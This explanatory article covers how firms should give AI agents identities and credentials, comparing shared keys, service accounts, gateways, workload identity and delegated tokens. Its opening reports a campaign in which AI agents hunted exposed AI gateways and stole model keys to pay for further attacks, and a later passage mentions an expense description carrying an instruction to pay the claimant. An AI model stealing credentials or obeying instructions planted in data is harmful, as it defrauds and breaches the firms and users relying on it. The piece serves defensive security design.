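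In the largest campaign, agents searched for AI gateways and applications exposed to the internet and stole the AI model keys they found there. The attackers then used those keys to pay for the model calls that found more keys. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents' records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them. Cybernews also reports that the campaign started on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. Amazon's summary gives those dates only as the period when its decoys captured the requests, so the campaign may have run for longer.

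Other companies besides Amazon have seen such attacks. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion that probably began at an exposed gateway and led to stolen credentials and access to the database behind it. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered another compromised gateway in July. Wiz, a cloud security company, ran decoys for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on gateways and MCP servers.

Infobae reports AWS figures showing that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in general rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technology rose by around 80 per cent. These attempts targeted decoys, so the figures measure attackers' interest well but don't show how many real systems they entered.

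Most of the gateways in these reports sit between an application and an AI model, so a thief who breaks into one gets keys to models rather than to a finance system. But eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that such gateways can also hold cloud permissions and connections to internal systems. A gateway that held the firm's finance key would be an even more valuable target.

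The attacks are a good reason to keep a gateway off the public internet but a weaker reason to remove it, because the keys would then be on the agents' servers. Kumar and colleagues are moving their gateway behind private tunnels. The user's software opens the connection, and the gateway needs no public address. The gateway still checks a token on every request through the tunnel.

### Why the monthly report may need its own account

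No user is signed in when the reporting agent starts work on the first of the month. The firm could use a standing grant to let it act with the finance director's authority, but then the monthly reports would stop when she left. The report belongs to the firm, and its contents shouldn't depend on who the director is.

A separate account can also have less authority than the director, who can read every claim and approve payments of any size. An account limited to reading last month's claims can't approve anything and, at ten claims per employee, can read only 2,000 records. If Carl's description contains an instruction to pay him, the reporting agent can't carry it out, though the text might still distort the report.

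This comparison assumes that the firm would pass on the director's authority without a separate limit for the agent. Under the intersection rule, a delegated token never allows more than the agent's own limit, so a separate account with the same limit is no safer. It is still simpler, because it needs no consent page, standing grant or token exchange.

A service account also suits a tool that gives Alice the average hotel price in Edinburgh, because she couldn't work that out from her own claims. The firm can let the tool's account read the amounts and cities without the names or descriptions. The tool shouldn't return an average when only a few people have stayed in a city, because it could reveal what one of them claimed.

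Service accounts deserve their bad reputation, but their faults come from how firms manage them. Kalyanasundaram objects that they have no designated owner, no expiry date and no link to anyone responsible. He cites an industry report that counts roughly 144 non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys, for every human one. At that ratio, a 200-person firm would have 28,800 to track. The firm can name the finance director's office as the owner of the reporting account, set a review date, and have the agent sign in with its workload identity so that the account has no permanent key.

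This arrangement is safe as long as the account is used only to produce the report. If managers start asking the reporting agent questions, the firm again has a shared service account, through which each manager can reach 2,000 claims.

The firm should also ask whether the report needs an agent to fetch its data. Ordinary code can run the same query every month and pass the totals to a model, which writes the text. The model then makes no tool calls, so the account's permissions can match a list of actions that a programmer wrote, as they could for the old two-o'clock job.

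### Whether an agent should act as itself

Identity companies disagree about whose identity an agent should act under. Okta argues that the principal is a person and an agent together, and that every record should identify both. Palo Alto Networks treats agents as machine workloads that first need their own identity, and adds a user's authority only when an agent acts for someone. Kalyanasundaram distinguishes agents working under their own permissions from those working for a user, and proposes different access rules for each.

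All of these positions suit what the companies sell. Okta sells a login service and controls for administrators' access, and it argues in its post that customers should get both from the same platform because a user's identity can get lost when a request passes between two vendors' systems. That can happen, but a customer can test for it by checking whether the user's name appears in the last system's log. Palo Alto Networks' product issues the workload identities that the company calls the foundation in its post.

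The positions are closer than they sound, since all three would give an agent working for Alice its own identity and authority that she has delegated. Okta and Kalyanasundaram also want the records to identify both Alice and the agent. Tasks that run without her are harder. In Okta's demonstration, the analyst had to be present for the token to be created, so the same procedure wouldn't work for an unattended job at 2 a.m. Kumar and colleagues never let an unattended job use a person's identity. Under their rule, Dana's nightly approvals would run through a service account, and somebody would have to copy her £1,000 limit into the account or the gateway and remember to update it when her limit changed.

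Surapani and colleagues treat the person as the source of authority and rank the organisation that runs the agent next, followed by the main agent, its sub-agents and the outside tools. They hold that a person should be able to trace an agent's use of their authority, limit it beforehand and contest it afterwards, and they find few documented deployments that reliably offer all of this. Their ranking also allows a firm to refuse something its user wants. The ranking fits Dana's approvals well but fits the monthly report less well, because the authority for the report comes from the firm.

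A firm can decide whose identity an agent should use by asking what should happen to the task if the person leaves. Dana's nightly approvals should stop that day because they rest on her judgement and her limit, so the agent should act as her delegate, under both her name and its own. The monthly report should continue, so that agent should act as itself, with a named owner. If the firm can't decide whether a task should stop or continue, it probably hasn't decided who is responsible for it.

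### Five arrangements against the four failures

The table assumes that several people use the agent and that the firm sets up each arrangement competently.

| Arrangement | Excess permission | Crossed user boundary | Lasting leak | Lost attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared permanent key | Covers the needs of every agent | Open | A copy works until someone replaces the key | The log names only the account |
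| Separate account and key per agent | Covers one agent's needs | Open | As above, but for one agent's access | The log names the agent but not the user |
| Permanent key behind a gateway | As narrow as the gateway's rules | Closed if the gateway checks whose data each request covers | The agent has no key to leak, but a breach of the gateway exposes it | The gateway's log names both, the finance system's only the account |
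| Workload identity | No change unless the firm also narrows the permissions | Open | A copy works for minutes or hours | The log names the program but not the user |
| Delegated token | As narrow as the grant | Closed if the finance system enforces the user's permissions | A copy works for minutes, a refresh token for longer | The finance system's log can name both |

Workload identity on its own mainly prevents credential leaks, which is less than its reputation suggests. It is most useful underneath a delegated token or a gateway, where it removes the secret the agent would otherwise need to sign in. For a firm that can't change its finance system this year, separate accounts are more useful than the table might suggest, because they need no new software and let the officer stop one agent without stopping the others.

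### Whether replacing keys lowers the number of incidents

The table describes how each arrangement works but gives no evidence that firms using it suffer fewer incidents. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many incidents occurred before or after their gateway. Oswal and Cadeddu run their system in a few private pilots and say they can't claim measured results.

A survey that found fewer incidents at firms with short-lived credentials would not prove that the credentials were the reason, because those firms probably differ in other ways. Suppose 100 firms have a dedicated security team and 10 per cent of them suffer an incident in a year, whatever credentials they use. Another 100 firms have no such team, and 30 per cent of them suffer one, again whatever credentials they use. If 80 firms in the first group and 20 in the second have replaced their static credentials, the survey would find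 incidents at 14 per cent of the firms with short-lived credentials and 26 per cent of the firms with static ones, even though the type of credential makes no difference within either group.

| | Firms | Incidents in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced static credentials | 100 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Kept static credentials | 100 | 2 + 24 = 26 |

In this example, firms that replaced their keys have just over half as many incidents as those that did not (14 versus 26), but the difference is due entirely to their security teams. Replacing the keys had no effect. A vendor could therefore mislead its customers by publishing these figures, even though they are accurate.

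Reporting can bias the comparison the other way. A firm whose logs identify the user and the agent will notice misuse that a firm with a shared account misses, so its incident count may rise after it improves its credentials.

A large company could get better evidence by moving its agents to short-lived credentials in random order. If it moved half of them in January and the rest in July, it could compare the two halves during the months between, with the same staff and the same attackers. It should count incidents by cause, because short-lived credentials can reduce thefts with old keys but have no obvious effect on a claim like Carl's. Serious incidents are rare, though, so one company might need years to collect enough of them.

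A leaked token stops working once it expires, which anyone can confirm by trying an expired one. How much harm this prevents depends on how often thieves use old credentials and whether they would find another way in.
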